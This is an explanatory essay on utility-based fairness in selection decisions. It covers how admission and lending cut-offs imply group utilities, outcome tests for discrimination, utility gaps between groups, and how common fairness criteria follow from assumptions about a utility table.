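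Case D′ is realistic. Su reports that Petersen and Novick had already noticed that Thorndike's and Cole's rules make access harder for a minority that does better than the majority, and that they gave Japanese and Chinese Americans as examples. Cole presented equal opportunity as a protection for applicants who could succeed, and a college that adopted it to help minorities would be surprised by this result. The values the rule implies depend on the groups' base rates and on how well the test predicts, neither of which the college chose.

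The figures of 4.8 and −0.3 depend on which loss is left free. If b₁ is fixed at 1 and c₁ is free, c₁ is about −0.3 in case D and 4.1 in case D′. The college in case D′ then seems to regard a minority applicant's failure as about four times as bad as a majority applicant's, which is harsh but not absurd. The college might instead add a fixed amount to the value of every minority acceptance, which would be 0.96 in case D and −0.92 in case D′. So we can't work out a college's values for particular outcomes from one pair of cut-offs. We can tell which group the college favours compared with equal utilities, and in all three calculations equal opportunity favours the minority in case D and the majority in case D′.

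Su also used her model to estimate the cost of equal opportunity. In one of her situations, with 2,500 applicants and a training cost of 10,000 dollars, using the cut-offs that maximise utility instead of the equal-opportunity ones would save 1,045,000 dollars. But this counts a failed minority trainee as costing only half as much as a failed majority trainee, assuming that the government subsidises minority places. Her model's cut-offs are bound to do better in this comparison because it uses the same utilities they were chosen to maximise. Someone who values equal opportunity for its own sake would reply that it is worth the million dollars.

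### Admissions at the City University of New York

Su then looked for the utilities implied by real admissions decisions. In 1970 the City University of New York began to admit every high-school graduate, but its four-year colleges had fewer places than applicants. She studied four of these colleges, labelled A to D. She counted a student as successful if their first-year grade average was at least 2.0. She predicted this average from admission tests, and also from high-school grades when comparing women with men. She inferred each college's cut-offs from the share of each group it had accepted.

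She had no record of individual applicants' race, so she compared applicants from high schools where fewer than 10 per cent of students were white with applicants from schools where more than 90 per cent were. At all four colleges, the applicant at the non-white cut-off had a lower chance of success than the applicant at the white one. At college C, the chances work out at about 0.39 and 0.80. If the other three losses are again 1, the implied loss from rejecting a non-white applicant who would succeed is about 1.6 at college A, 2.7 at B, 3.1 at C and 2.9 at D.

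The comparison of women and men was less consistent. Su analysed applicants from twelve high schools separately. For ten schools, the woman at the cut-off had a better chance of succeeding than the man, as if the colleges held women to a higher standard. For the other two, her chance was worse. With the same method, the implied loss from rejecting a woman who would succeed ranges from about −0.9 for one school to 5.2 for another. Su thought it unlikely that a central admissions office would hold different values for different high schools, and blamed the inconsistency on the university's failure to state its utilities.

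Poor data could explain it equally well. The school with the figure of −0.9 had 35 female and 23 male applicants, so a few grades could change the result. Su also didn't know how the university had chosen its students, and she warns that the selection procedures she studied may be only hypothetical. If the colleges considered anything besides her predictors, the people at her calculated cut-offs were not the last ones accepted. The study demonstrates the method well but is weak evidence of what the university valued.

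### Darlington's bonus

Richard Darlington suggested in 1971 that an institution should decide how much extra it values minority applicants. In Cole's account, the institution chooses a number k such that a minority member who performs at level Y is as desirable as a majority member who performs at Y + k. If k is half a grade point, a minority applicant with a predicted average of 2.5 ranks equally with a majority applicant whose predicted average is 3.0. If k is zero, the procedure is essentially Cleary's. Darlington wanted to replace the term "cultural fairness" with "cultural optimality", meaning the best balance between performance and the inclusion of different groups.

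Su found that the bonus amounts to valuing the two groups equally while setting a lower standard of success for the minority. With a bonus of half a grade point, the college might count an average of 1.5 as a success for minority students and 2.0 as a success for everyone else. Applicants at the two cut-offs then have almost the same chance of reaching their own group's standard. Described this way, the policy may sound worse than "a bonus for inclusion", but the college accepts the same people.

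Petersen and Novick credited Darlington as the only one of the earlier authors to address utility, but complained that he had no formal utility function. He replied in 1976 that readers could translate his earlier papers into decision theory by reading "utility" wherever he had written "criterion". According to Roach, Darlington insisted that policymakers, not a mechanical formula, should set the size of the bonus in light of social, historical and political considerations. Lee Cronbach, who had helped bring decision theory into psychological testing, similarly warned in the same journal issue, "Utility theory cannot be expected to crank out a just answer". Both accepted the arithmetic, but neither thought it could determine how large the bonus should be, or whether there should be one.

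### Tastes and beliefs

Economists had been studying unequal utilities since 1957, when Gary Becker published *The Economics of Discrimination*. Becker described prejudice as a taste that people are willing to pay for. An employer with a taste for discrimination acts as if hiring a member of the disliked group cost more than it does, and Becker called this imaginary extra cost the discrimination coefficient. The lender's penalty of 0.6 for loans to group B is a coefficient of this kind. Because of this penalty, the lender refuses 20 loans with an expected gain of 0.5 each, giving up an expected total of 10. Darlington's bonus has the same form but the opposite sign.

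People who value two groups equally can also treat them differently because they hold different beliefs about each group. This is statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow analysed in the early 1970s. Suppose the lender dislikes no one and has correct beliefs about both groups, but sees only a short file on each applicant. A certain kind of file is twice as common among people who would repay as among people who would default. In group A, where 70 of 100 would repay, the odds of repayment given this file are 2 × 70/30, a chance of 0.82. In group B, where 58 of 100 would repay, they are 2 × 58/42, a chance of 0.73. The lender's threshold is 0.8, so it accepts the applicant from A and refuses the one from B, although their files are identical.

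Beliefs can also differ because the decision-maker has better information about one group than about another, a difference that someone looking only for prejudiced utilities would miss. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021) note that people often attribute discrimination in hiring or college admission to the decision-maker's bias against disadvantaged groups. They study a decision-maker whose estimates of candidates' quality are noisier for one group than for the other, which they argue is a key feature of many selection problems.

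Tastes and mistaken beliefs can be hard to tell apart from outside, though better data would correct only the beliefs. A lender that underestimates every group B applicant's chance of repaying by 0.12 estimates 0.78 for an applicant whose chance is 0.9, and refuses her. This lender makes the same decisions about group B as the lender with a penalty of 0.6, because that penalty raises the threshold by 0.6/5, or 0.12.

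### Inferring unequal utilities from outcomes

Becker also proposed a way to detect prejudice. If a lender accepts only exceptionally good applicants from group B, they should repay more often than borrowers from group A. An outcome test therefore compares success rates among accepted people and treats a higher rate in one group as a sign of bias against it. Suppose the lender accepts anyone in A whose chance of repaying is at least 0.7, but requires at least 0.9 in B. Then 64 of 80 borrowers from A repay (80 per cent), compared with 18 of 20 from B (90 per cent), and the test correctly indicates bias against B.

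But the test compares averages, whereas a threshold affects only the people close to it. Under the regulator's rule, which sets a cut-off of 0.7 for everyone, the repayment rates were 80 per cent in A and 77 per cent in B. The test would suggest bias in favour of B, although the rates differ only because A has more applicants with a 0.9 chance of repaying. The rates can also be almost equal when the lender favours one group. Suppose it requires a chance of at least 0.7 in B, but in A also accepts six applicants whose chance is 0.3. The repayment rates are then 76.5 per cent in A and 76.7 per cent in B.

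*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2017) illustrates this problem with police who search drivers for contraband. In the example, each white driver has either a 1 or a 75 per cent chance of carrying contraband, and each black driver has either a 1 or a 50 per cent chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10 per cent chance find contraband on 75 per cent of the white drivers they search and 50 per cent of the black drivers. Under the outcome test, the lower rate for black drivers would indicate that officers search them on weaker evidence, even though the officers apply the same threshold to everyone.

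Simoiu and colleagues developed an alternative to the outcome test, the threshold test, which estimates each group's threshold and its distribution of risk together. They applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found lower thresholds for searching black and Hispanic drivers than for white drivers. They also found that the outcome test could mislead in practice. But the threshold test needs assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions, because the police data contain no risk score for each driver.

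Other researchers look for the marginal cases directly, by comparing strict and lenient decision-makers. Suppose two loan officers receive similar applicants by chance. For every 100 applicants from group B, the strict officer accepts 20, of whom 18 repay, and the lenient one accepts 60, of whom 46 repay. The lenient officer makes 40 more loans and gets 28 more repayments, so the marginal borrowers repay 70 per cent of the time. For every 100 applicants from group A, the strict officer accepts 40, of whom 36 repay, and the lenient one accepts 80, of whom 64 repay. The marginal borrowers in group A therefore repay at the same rate, 28 out of 40, and there is no sign of bias. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang used this method in 2018 to study bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia, where courts assign judges to cases more or less at random. White defendants on the margin of release were over 20 percentage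 points more likely to be rearrested than black ones. They concluded that the judges were biased against black defendants, probably because of exaggerated stereotypes about how dangerous it was to release them.

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2024) question such conclusions in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*. They argue that even when the marginal cases are correctly identified, an unbiased decision-maker can have different success rates for each group's marginal cases, because she may care about more than the outcome the researcher measures. For example, a lender might count loans to new businesses as worth an extra 0.5, regardless of the owner's group. Its threshold is 0.7 for new businesses and 0.8 for everyone else. If more of group B's marginal applicants own new businesses, its marginal borrowers will repay less often. A researcher who can't see which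 loans went to new businesses would wrongly conclude that the lender favors group B.

According to Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, the test is valid if, among cases that look the same to the researcher, decisions differ only because expected outcomes differ. They consider this a strong assumption that researchers must defend with detailed knowledge of the institution, although some of its implications can be checked in the data. The assumption is more plausible for a bank that cares about repayment than for a judge, who may also consider the seriousness of the charge or the effect of detention on a family.

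A similar difficulty arises when the costs themselves differ. If homes in group B's neighbourhoods fetch less at auction, a default there might cost the lender 6 instead of 4, and its threshold for group B would be 6/7, or about 0.86. An outcome test at the margin would correctly show that the lender holds group B to a higher standard, but the lender may have no taste for discrimination. Both this lender and a prejudiced one have unequal utilities, so calling their treatment of group B unfair requires a view about which reasons for unequal utilities are acceptable.

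### Prejudice or inclusion?

Su's answer, that a procedure is fair to those who agree with its utilities, is not enough. If a lender published its penalty of 0.6 for group B and its customers in group A approved, the penalty would be no fairer. Publishing it does put some pressure on the lender, which would have to defend the penalty to the people it harms, and disliking them is a weak defence. A college that gives a bonus to a group can defend it better. Su lists considerations that could reasonably affect the college's utilities, such as the cost of the programme and what a successful student might contribute to the college or to her own group. These are consequences of accepting someone, and a person with no special liking for the group could still recognise them.

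But real costs don't always justify unequal utilities, because it also matters where the costs come from. Becker's theory also covers customers' tastes. If customers avoid a shop that employs members of a minority, hiring them costs the owner money, even if the owner is free of prejudice. The owner's utilities describe the consequences accurately, but most of us would not accept the loss as an excuse, since it exists only because of other people's dislike.

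The decision-maker's utilities also leave out what happens to the applicants. In the lending example, the penalty of 0.6 deprives 20 people in group B of loans worth 8 to each, a loss of 160. The bonus of 0.6 gives 40 people loans worth 4 to each, a gain of 160. It costs the lender 20 in expected profit, but nobody in group A loses a loan. These effects on applicants are a strong reason to treat the penalty and the bonus differently, whatever anyone's motives.

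The case for a bonus is weaker when money is short. With enough for only 60 loans, the lender lends to the 60 applicants with a chance of 0.9, and a bonus of 0.6 doesn't change that. But if the bonus is greater than 1, the 40 group B applicants with a chance of 0.7 take the place of all 40 group A applicants with a chance of 0.9. Group A loses 320 and group B gains 160. Defending that requires giving more weight to gains in group B or pointing to benefits beyond the applicants. A bonus can also harm the people it brings in. With unlimited money, a bonus above 2.5 would lead the lender to accept group B applicants with a chance of 0.3, who would lose 4 each on average.

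Some critics object to any use of group membership, whatever its effects. Even when the bonus takes nothing away from group A, the lender accepts an applicant in group B who has a 0.7 chance of repaying and refuses one in group A with the same chance. The refused applicant can fairly ask why she doesn't get the bonus too. Extending it to all 40 such applicants in group A would cost the lender another 20. If the lender can't afford that, it has to limit the bonus, but it still needs a separate reason for choosing group B, such as past exclusion or a shortage of other lenders.

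Gottfredson, in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, criticises psychologists who claimed a scientific justification for adjusting test scores by race. She argues that valid and unbiased tests will often produce racial imbalance as long as large differences in job-related skills remain, and that employers can often avoid this imbalance only through unlawful preferences. Darlington's approach at least avoids presenting a preference as a correction to the test. An employer that adds a bonus has to admit that it is choosing to favour a group, and critics can then dispute the bonus's size and the reasons for it.

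## When do two groups fare equally well under a decision rule?

Under the lender's ordinary threshold of 0.8, group A does better on average than group B. In group A, 40 applicants get loans worth 8 each to them and 60 get nothing, so the average is 320/100 = 3.2. In group B, only 20 applicants get such loans, and the average is 1.6. The bonus of 0.6 for group B leads the lender to accept the group's 40 applicants with a 0.7 chance of repaying, which makes the two averages equal, an effect that doesn't appear in the lender's own utilities.

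The difference between two groups' average expected utility as decision subjects is the utility gap. Four rules for the lender give these results:

| Rule | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Average in A | Average in B | Utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's threshold, 0.8 | 40 | 20 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Equal acceptance at 40% | 40 | 40 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 40% in A, 60% in B | 40 | 60 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0 |
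| Applicants' threshold, 0.5 | 80 | 60 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

Equal acceptance only halves the gap. Group B has only 20 applicants with a 0.9 chance of repaying, so its other 20 loans go to people with a 0.7 chance, to whom a loan is worth 4 instead of 8. The gap closes when group B's acceptance rate reaches 60 per cent, which brings its average to 3.2. Group B can't do better than that, because everyone still without a loan has a 0.3 chance of repaying and would be worse off with one. In the last row, every applicant gets the decision that is best for her, and the gap is 1.6 again.

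Authors differ on whether the sign of the gap matters. Fadina and Schmidt subtract the legally protected group's average from that of the other, "standard" group. They call a positive result a disadvantage, allow for a tolerance, and do not object if the protected group has the higher average. Wilms and Heitz use the absolute difference in their worked example, so a gap in either direction counts. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026), which compares environmental policies, also uses the absolute difference.

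### The formula

A group's average is the sum of four terms, one for each cell of the utility table, each multiplying a utility by the share of the group in that cell. Fadina and Schmidt simplify it with two substitutions. The accepted people in the bad state are all the accepted people minus those in the good state:

P(accept, bad) = P(accept) − P(accept, good)

Likewise, the rejected people in the good state are all the rejected people minus those in the bad state:

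P(reject, good) = 1 − P(accept) − P(reject, bad)

Putting these into the sum and collecting terms gives

Average utility = P(accept, good) × [u(accept, good) − u(accept, bad)]
+ P(reject, bad) × [u(reject, bad) − u(reject, good)]
+ P(accept) × [u(accept, bad) − u(reject, good)]
+ u(reject, good)

To get the utility gap, we replace each probability with the difference between the two groups' probabilities. The last line drops out because it is the same for both groups. In the lending example, the three brackets are 20, 0 and −10. Under the lender's threshold, 36 per cent of group A and 18 per cent of group B get a loan and repay it, and the acceptance rates are 40 and 20 per cent. The gap is 20 × 0.18 − 10 × 0.20 = 3.6 − 2 = 1.6, as before.

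The formula uses joint probabilities, which are shares of the whole group, whereas the rates in most fairness criteria are shares of part of the group, such as the people who would repay. The middle term is zero here because a refusal is worth the same whether or not the applicant would have repaid. This helps a lender, who never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.

### How much can a small difference in probability hide?

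Exact parity between groups is rare, partly because the probabilities are estimates, so a regulator might accept a rule that comes close. Fadina and Schmidt call a rule ε-fair if the distance between the two groups' probabilities is less than some small number ε. They prove that ε-fairness does not limit the gap between the groups' utilities. If the groups differ at all in their shares of accepted good-state people or of rejected bad-state people, then for any number K there is a utility table that makes this gap at least K.

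The proof sets the value of every outcome but one to 0. If the share of people who are accepted and in the good state is 0.001 higher in one group, and that outcome is worth 1 million, the groups' average utilities differ by 1,000. If it is worth 1 billion, they differ by 1 million.

The proposition is less alarming than it sounds because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every number in the table by a thousand makes the gap a thousand times larger without making anybody worse off. The proposition has more force when the table is in money or years of life, where the unit means something. A difference of one in a thousand is trivial for a shop's discount scheme and serious for a treatment that saves lives, but ε is the same in both cases.

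Limited stakes limit the gap between the two groups. If each of the three brackets in the formula is at most K in absolute value, and each of the three probability differences is at most ε, then each product is at most εK and the gap is at most 3εK. In the lending example K is 20, so if the probabilities differ by at most 0.01, the gap is at most 0.6.

The bound 3εK is often far too high. Under the lender's threshold, the largest probability difference is 0.20, so the bound is 12, but the actual gap is 1.6. A tighter bound uses the share of one group that would have to change cells for the two groups to match. Here that share is 20 per cent, since group A has 18 points more in the accept-good cell and 2 points more in the accept-bad cell. Moving one person changes the total by at most 20, the difference between the best and worst outcomes, so the gap is at most 0.20 × 20 = 4. This bound is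 still higher than the actual gap because group A's extra defaulters partly offset its extra repaid loans.

### Which parity conditions guarantee no gap?

If the four joint probabilities are the same in both groups, the gap is zero whatever the utilities. Three are enough, since all four add up to 1. Fadina and Schmidt also give combinations of familiar criteria that lead to the same result:

- Equal base rates together with equalized odds.
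- Acceptance parity together with equal accuracy of both decisions, meaning equal shares of good-state people among the accepted and of bad-state people among the rejected.
- Acceptance parity together with predictive parity, if a refusal is worth the same in both states.

For the first combination, they also require u(accept, bad) to equal u(reject, good), but this is unnecessary. Equal base rates and equalized odds already make each of the four joint probabilities the same for both groups, so the groups fare equally well under any utility table.

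The lender can't achieve the first two combinations, because both imply equal base rates and the groups' base rates are 0.70 and 0.58. The third is possible if the lender accepts 20 applicants with a 0.9 chance of repaying from each group. The acceptance rates and repayment rates then match, and both averages are 1.6. But this means refusing 20 people in group A who would have gained 8 each, without making anyone in group B better off.

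Two groups can fare unequally even under a rule that satisfies both acceptance parity and equalized odds. When base rates differ, a rule can meet both only if it accepts good-state and bad-state people at the same rate, as a lottery would. If the lender accepts a random 40 per cent of each group, the average utility is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 in group A and 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 in group B. Everyone has the same chance of a loan, but there is a gap of 0.96 because a random loan is worth more in the group that repays more often.

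The second combination also has a version for acceptance rates that are only nearly equal. The bound is then (1 + 2Γ)εK, where ε is the difference in acceptance rates and Γ is the higher of the two accuracies. Fadina and Schmidt point out that this improves on 3εK when Γ is small. But a small Γ means that neither decision is right very often, and when Γ is 0.9 the bound is still 2.8εK.

All these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They prevent a gap between the groups under every utility table, or under every table with equal refusal cells. Someone who knows the table has only one equation to satisfy, and can often satisfy it with quite different rates, as the lender does with 40 and 60 per cent.

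### A college with equal admission rates

In Fadina and Schmidt's college example, a completed degree is worth 170,000 and both dropping out and being turned away are worth 0. The college admits 80 per cent of each group. Of those admitted, 90 per cent of the standard group and 70 per cent of the protected group finish. The utility gap is

170,000 × (0.8 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 170,000 × 0.16 = 27,200

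Admitting more of the protected group narrows the gap but can't close it. If the college admits the whole group, 70 per cent will finish, compared with 72 per cent of the standard group, leaving a gap of 170,000 × 0.02 = 3,400. Equality would require an admission rate of 0.72/0.70, or about 103 per cent. Fadina and Schmidt conclude that the college has to improve the protected group's completion rate. The calculation even overstates what admissions policy can achieve, because it assumes that the last fifth of applicants would finish as often as the first four fifths.

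With a fixed number of places, the college can reach equality by moving places from the standard group to the protected group. Suppose it has 1,000 places for 1,250 applicants, 250 of them from the protected group. Admitting about 97.3 per cent of the protected group and 75.7 per cent of the standard group makes the averages equal. This moves about 43 places, and the college produces roughly 9 fewer graduates out of 860.

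Student debt widens the gap. If dropping out is worth −60,000, the gap at equal admission rates rises to 230,000 × 0.16 = 36,800. Admitting everyone in the protected group now leaves a gap of 16,600, because some of the extra students drop out with debts.

The figure of 170,000 is doubtful. In *The Unfairness of ε-Fairness* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, Fadina and Schmidt obtain it by subtracting expected lifetime earnings of 1,420,000 for people with a high-school education from 1,590,000 for people with "some college". That label usually means people who attended college but did not complete a degree. If it does here, the figure is closer to the value of dropping out than to the value of finishing. The argument still holds, because the 103 per cent depends only on the completion rates, as long as dropping out and being turned away are worth the same.

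### A mortgage lender with equal approval rates

In the mortgage example, a buyer ends up with 310,000 after repaying, 160,000 after defaulting and 190,000 after being refused. The bank accepts 80 per cent of each group. Of those accepted, 95 per cent repay in the standard group and 90 per cent in the protected group. The probability of being accepted and repaying is therefore 0.76 for the standard group and 0.72 for the protected group. Repaying leaves a buyer 150,000 better off than defaulting, so the standard group's average outcome is higher by 150,000 × 0.04 = 6,000.

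Fadina and Schmidt then find that an acceptance rate of 60 per cent for the protected group would close the gap. They call it surprising that accepting fewer people would help the group, and attribute this to the harm of default.

The result comes from an error in the calculation, which lowers the acceptance rate from 0.8 to 0.6 but leaves the joint probability of acceptance and repayment at 0.72. That probability can't exceed the acceptance rate. If 90 per cent of the remaining borrowers repay, it falls to 0.54. The protected group's average then drops from 274,000 to 253,000 while the standard group's stays at 280,000, so the proposed remedy widens the gap from 6,000 to 27,000.

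A consistent calculation starts with the value of a mortgage compared with a refusal. For a borrower in the standard group, this is 0.95 × 310,000 + 0.05 × 160,000 − 190,000 = 112,500, and for one in the protected group it is 105,000. The standard group's average gain is 0.8 × 112,500 = 90,000. For the protected group to reach the same average, its acceptance rate has to rise to 90,000/105,000, or about 86 per cent. If the additional borrowers had only a 0.7 chance of repaying, the rate would have to rise to 88 per cent.

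Refusing more people could help the group only if they were very likely to default. By these figures, the buyer gains 120,000 from a mortgage she repays and loses 30,000 from a default, so her threshold is a repayment probability of 30,000/150,000 = 0.2. Even if a bank refused exactly those people in the protected group who would default, the group's average would rise only to 276,400. Fadina and Schmidt's other recommendation, to make default less damaging, does work. If a defaulting buyer kept 250,000 instead of 160,000, the gap at equal acceptance rates would be 2,400.

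American data suggest that this concern is realistic. In *Racial Disparities in Housing Returns*, Kermani and Wong (2026) find that Black and Hispanic homeowners earn lower returns on their houses than white homeowners because they more often lose them in foreclosures or other distressed sales. In the working-paper version, the difference is 2.3 percentage points a year for homes bought with a mortgage. Among homes sold without distress, the gap between Black and white owners is less than 0.4 points, and Hispanic owners earn higher returns than white owners. Kermani and Wong estimate that equal returns would narrow the Black-white gap in housing wealth at retirement by 37 per cent, while equal rates of first-time home purchase would barely narrow it.

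These financial returns leave out the value of living in one's own home, but they show that getting a loan and benefiting from it can diverge on a large scale. They also cast doubt on simply raising the acceptance rate, since Kermani and Wong attribute over half of the growth in the racial gap in distressed sales during the Great Recession to the earlier expansion of credit.

Homes in the neighbourhoods where Black and Hispanic owners lived also lost more of their value in distressed sales, so the utility of the accept-bad cell differed between groups. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) suggests a similar difference in the reject-good cell, because qualified applicants from disadvantaged groups often have fewer alternatives if a lender or employer turns them down. When cell utilities differ between groups, equal joint probabilities no longer guarantee equal average utilities. If refusal lowered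 the utility of group B's good-state applicants by 2 each and did not affect group A's, the 40 such applicants refused in group B would lower the group's average by 0.8, and the gap would be 2.4 instead of 1.6.

### Levels and gains

So far, a refusal in the lending example has been worth 0 to everyone. Suppose instead that people who would repay have better prospects with or without the loan, and that including these in the table adds 5 to both good-state cells. Then u(accept, good) is 15, u(reject, good) is 5, and the applicant's threshold is still 0.5.

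The utility gap does change, although a loan changes each applicant's utility by the same amount as before. Group A's average rises by 5 × 0.70 = 3.5 and group B's by 5 × 0.58 = 2.9, so every gap in the table above grows by 0.6. Even if the lender refuses everyone, there is a gap of 0.6. Accepting 60 per cent of group B no longer produces equality. Loans can't raise group B's average any further, so to restore equality the lender would have to refuse seven or eight of group A's safest applicants as well.

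Wilms and Heitz's notation separates the two things that the gap now mixes. A person's expected utility is what she would have after a refusal, plus, if the decision-maker accepts her, what acceptance adds. For a person with chance p, the two parts are

After a refusal: u(reject, bad) + p × [u(reject, good) − u(reject, bad)]

Added by acceptance: p × b − (1 − p) × c

The decision affects only whether she gets the second part. Comparing levels uses the sum of both parts, while comparing gains uses only what acceptance adds. Fadina and Schmidt compare levels. Viviano and Bradic (2020) study social and health programmes in *Fair Policy Targeting*. They define a group's welfare by its gains over receiving no treatment, so the gap between groups is always zero when nobody is treated.

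Ordinary people judge some inequalities by whether the groups end up at equal levels and others by whether they gain equally. Tsuchiya and Dolan (2009), in *Equality of what in health?*, asked about 120 residents of Sheffield to rank health programmes for two groups with life expectancies of 73 and 78 years. Three of the programmes added four years in total, split 4 and 0, 3 and 1, or 2 and 2 between the worse-off and better-off groups. Someone who wants equal levels should prefer them in that order, and someone who wants equal gains should prefer the reverse.

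When the groups were the lowest and highest social classes, 44 per cent of respondents gave the first ranking and 9 per cent the second. When the groups were men and women, with the same life expectancies, the shares were 33 and 35 per cent. Tsuchiya and Dolan had expected this because earlier research suggested that people find health differences between classes more unfair than those between the sexes. The sample was small and few of those they invited took part, but the pattern makes sense. If the existing inequality is unjust, people want new benefits to correct it. Otherwise, more of them are content with an even split.

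### Which comparison tracks unfairness in the decision?

Two groups' levels of utility can differ even when a lender has made no loans, so they are a poor guide to whether it has decided unfairly. But equal gains are not an obvious standard either. *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023) gives an example in which a clinical team decides which cancer patients should have surgery. Surgery raises a patient's chance of surviving for two years by more when the illness is more severe, and at any given severity it helps men and women equally. The men tend to be more severely ill, so when the team operates on everyone above a certain severity, it operates on 75 per cent of the men and 25 per cent of the women.

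Their equations imply that 37 per cent of the men and 43 per cent of the women would survive without surgery. Under the policy, 56 per cent of the men and 49 per cent of the women survive. The women's survival rate goes from about 7 points above the men's to about 7 points below it, and the increase is 19 points for men but 6 for women. By either measure, the policy now leaves women worse off than men, although the team ignored sex and operated on the patients it expected to help most.

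Plecko and Bareinboim propose a different test, benefit fairness, which requires that people with the same expected benefit have the same chance of acceptance, whatever their group. The surgeons pass this test, and a lender with a single threshold also passes if everyone has the same utility table. The rule that equalises average utility in the lending example fails because, among applicants with a 0.7 chance of repaying, those in group B get loans and those in group A don't, although the expected benefit of a loan is 4 for both.

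A comparison of gains also needs a baseline, and refusing everyone is only one possibility. Under the lender's threshold of 0.8, the choice of baseline changes which group appears to be ahead:

| Compared with | Group A | Group B | Who does better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing everyone | +3.2 | +1.6 | A, by 1.6 |
| Accepting everyone | −0.8 | 0 | B, by 0.8 |
| The best decision for each applicant | −1.6 | −1.6 | Neither |

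Refusing everyone is a natural baseline for a lender, because that is what happens if the lender does nothing. For a judge deciding on pretrial detention, doing nothing would mean releasing everyone, so the second row would be the natural baseline.

The third row comes closest to measuring what the decision-maker does to each group, because it counts only the benefits the lender withholds and the harmful loans it makes. The lender withholds loans worth 4 from 40 people in each group, so both shortfalls are 1.6. A prejudiced lender with a penalty of 0.6 for group B would refuse everyone in that group, which would raise B's shortfall to 3.2 and leave A's unchanged.

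Two groups can have equal shortfalls and still be treated unequally. A lender could refuse group B's 20 safest applicants and accept the 40 with a 0.7 chance of repaying, and the group's shortfall would again be 1.6. This lender would violate benefit fairness, since group A's safest applicants get loans.

Neither test accounts for why group B has fewer safe applicants. Plecko and Bareinboim recognise that group membership can itself affect how much a person benefits, and that benefit fairness may need strengthening if some of that influence is discriminatory. Kermani and Wong trace part of the difference in distressed sales to differences in savings and income stability. If group B's applicants default more often because earlier discrimination left them with less to fall back on, the gap of 1.6 under the lender's threshold is an injustice even though the lender's decisions did not create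 it. The lender may then have a reason to help close the gap, but because of the earlier discrimination, not because it compares applicants unfairly.

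## What do the usual fairness criteria assume about utilities?

The utility gap compares whole groups, so an applicant who would default counts as much as one who would repay. A lender could object that people who would default have no claim to a loan, so a fair comparison should leave them out. With the lender's threshold of 0.8, the 70 applicants in group A who would repay gain 5.1 each on average, and the 58 in group B gain 3.1. Leaving out those who would default therefore raises the gap from 1.6 to 2.0.

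Anyone who adopts one of the usual fairness criteria takes a position on questions like this, often without noticing. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, make the positions visible by splitting a fairness judgement into four parts:

- Utility table: how good or bad each of the four outcomes is for the decision subject.
- Groups: which social groups to compare.
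- Claim differentiator: a feature, such as being in the good state, that justifies different moral claims to utility. People who share the feature have equal claims.
- Distribution rule: which spread of utility between the groups is just. It might be equality, or it might be maximin, which makes the worse-off group as well off as possible.

The usual criteria all go with equality. If J is the claim differentiator and j is a value of it that matters morally, they require

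E(u | J = j, A) = E(u | J = j, B)

where E stands for the average utility of the people described in the brackets.

The choice of groups matters because a lender can often equalise two groups' averages by changing a few decisions without treating anyone more fairly, and because two groups can differ by chance. Hertweck and colleagues therefore compare only groups in which membership plausibly causes inequality, such as races in a racist society. They admit that this is a practical remedy and that some of the inequality between such groups may still have other causes.

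They leave the claim differentiator to context and moral theory. Need may be the right one in some settings and contribution in others. Luck egalitarians, who accept inequalities that come from people's choices but not from their circumstances, would compare people who have made similar choices. In a case study of a bank, Hertweck and colleagues imagine that representatives of the applicants agree to compare only the women and men who would repay. Equal claims need not lead to equal shares, however. Someone can think equal contributors deserve the same and still reject equality when it can be reached only by making people worse off.

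### Deriving the criteria

Suppose that everyone has the same claim, that acceptance is worth u(accept) in both states, and that refusal is worth u(reject) in both states. A group's average utility is then

u(reject) + [u(accept) − u(reject)] × P(accept | group)

Only the acceptance rate can differ between groups, so equal utility and acceptance parity are the same condition as long as acceptance and refusal have different utilities.

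Now suppose that only people in the good state have a claim. The two bad-state cells drop out, and the average among the people who remain is

u(reject, good) + b × P(accept | good, group)

where b is again u(accept, good) − u(reject, good). If b is not zero, the averages are equal exactly when equal opportunity holds. For equalized odds, we also compare people in the bad state with each other. Their average is

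u(reject, bad) − c × P(accept | bad, group)

where c is u(reject, bad) − u(accept, bad). It may be positive or negative, but not zero.

For predictive parity, the people with a claim are those whom the decision-maker has accepted. Their average is

u(accept, bad) + [u(accept, good) − u(accept, bad)] × P(good | accept, group)

Baumann and colleagues treat several less common criteria in the same way, and each requires the utility table to be the same for both groups.

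| Criterion | Who is compared across groups | Condition on the utility table |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance parity | Everyone | The state makes no difference, but the decision does |
| Conditional acceptance parity | People who share a legitimate feature, such as income | The same |
| Equal opportunity | People in the good state | u(accept, good) ≠ u(reject, good) |
| Equal false positive rates | People in the bad state | u(accept, bad) ≠ u(reject, bad) |
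| Equalized odds | People in the same state | Both of the two conditions above |
| Predictive parity | Accepted people | u(accept, good) ≠ u(accept, bad) |
| Equal false omission rates | Rejected people | u(reject, good) ≠ u(reject, bad) |
| Sufficiency | People who received the same decision | Both of the two conditions above |

These are the conditions under which a criterion amounts to equal utility, but people can also support a criterion for other reasons. A medical school might want equal admission rates so that patients can find doctors from their own community, regardless of how much the students benefit from admission.

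### What each criterion says about a loan

Acceptance parity assumes that a loan has the same utility for someone who will default as for someone who will repay. This is false in the lending example, where a loan is worth −10 to someone who will default and +10 to someone who will repay.

Under equal opportunity, the two outcomes can differ, but what happens to defaulters has no bearing on fairness. A lender could therefore meet the criterion while ruining hundreds of people with loans they can't repay. Baumann and colleagues ask whether it is morally acceptable to ignore these consequences.

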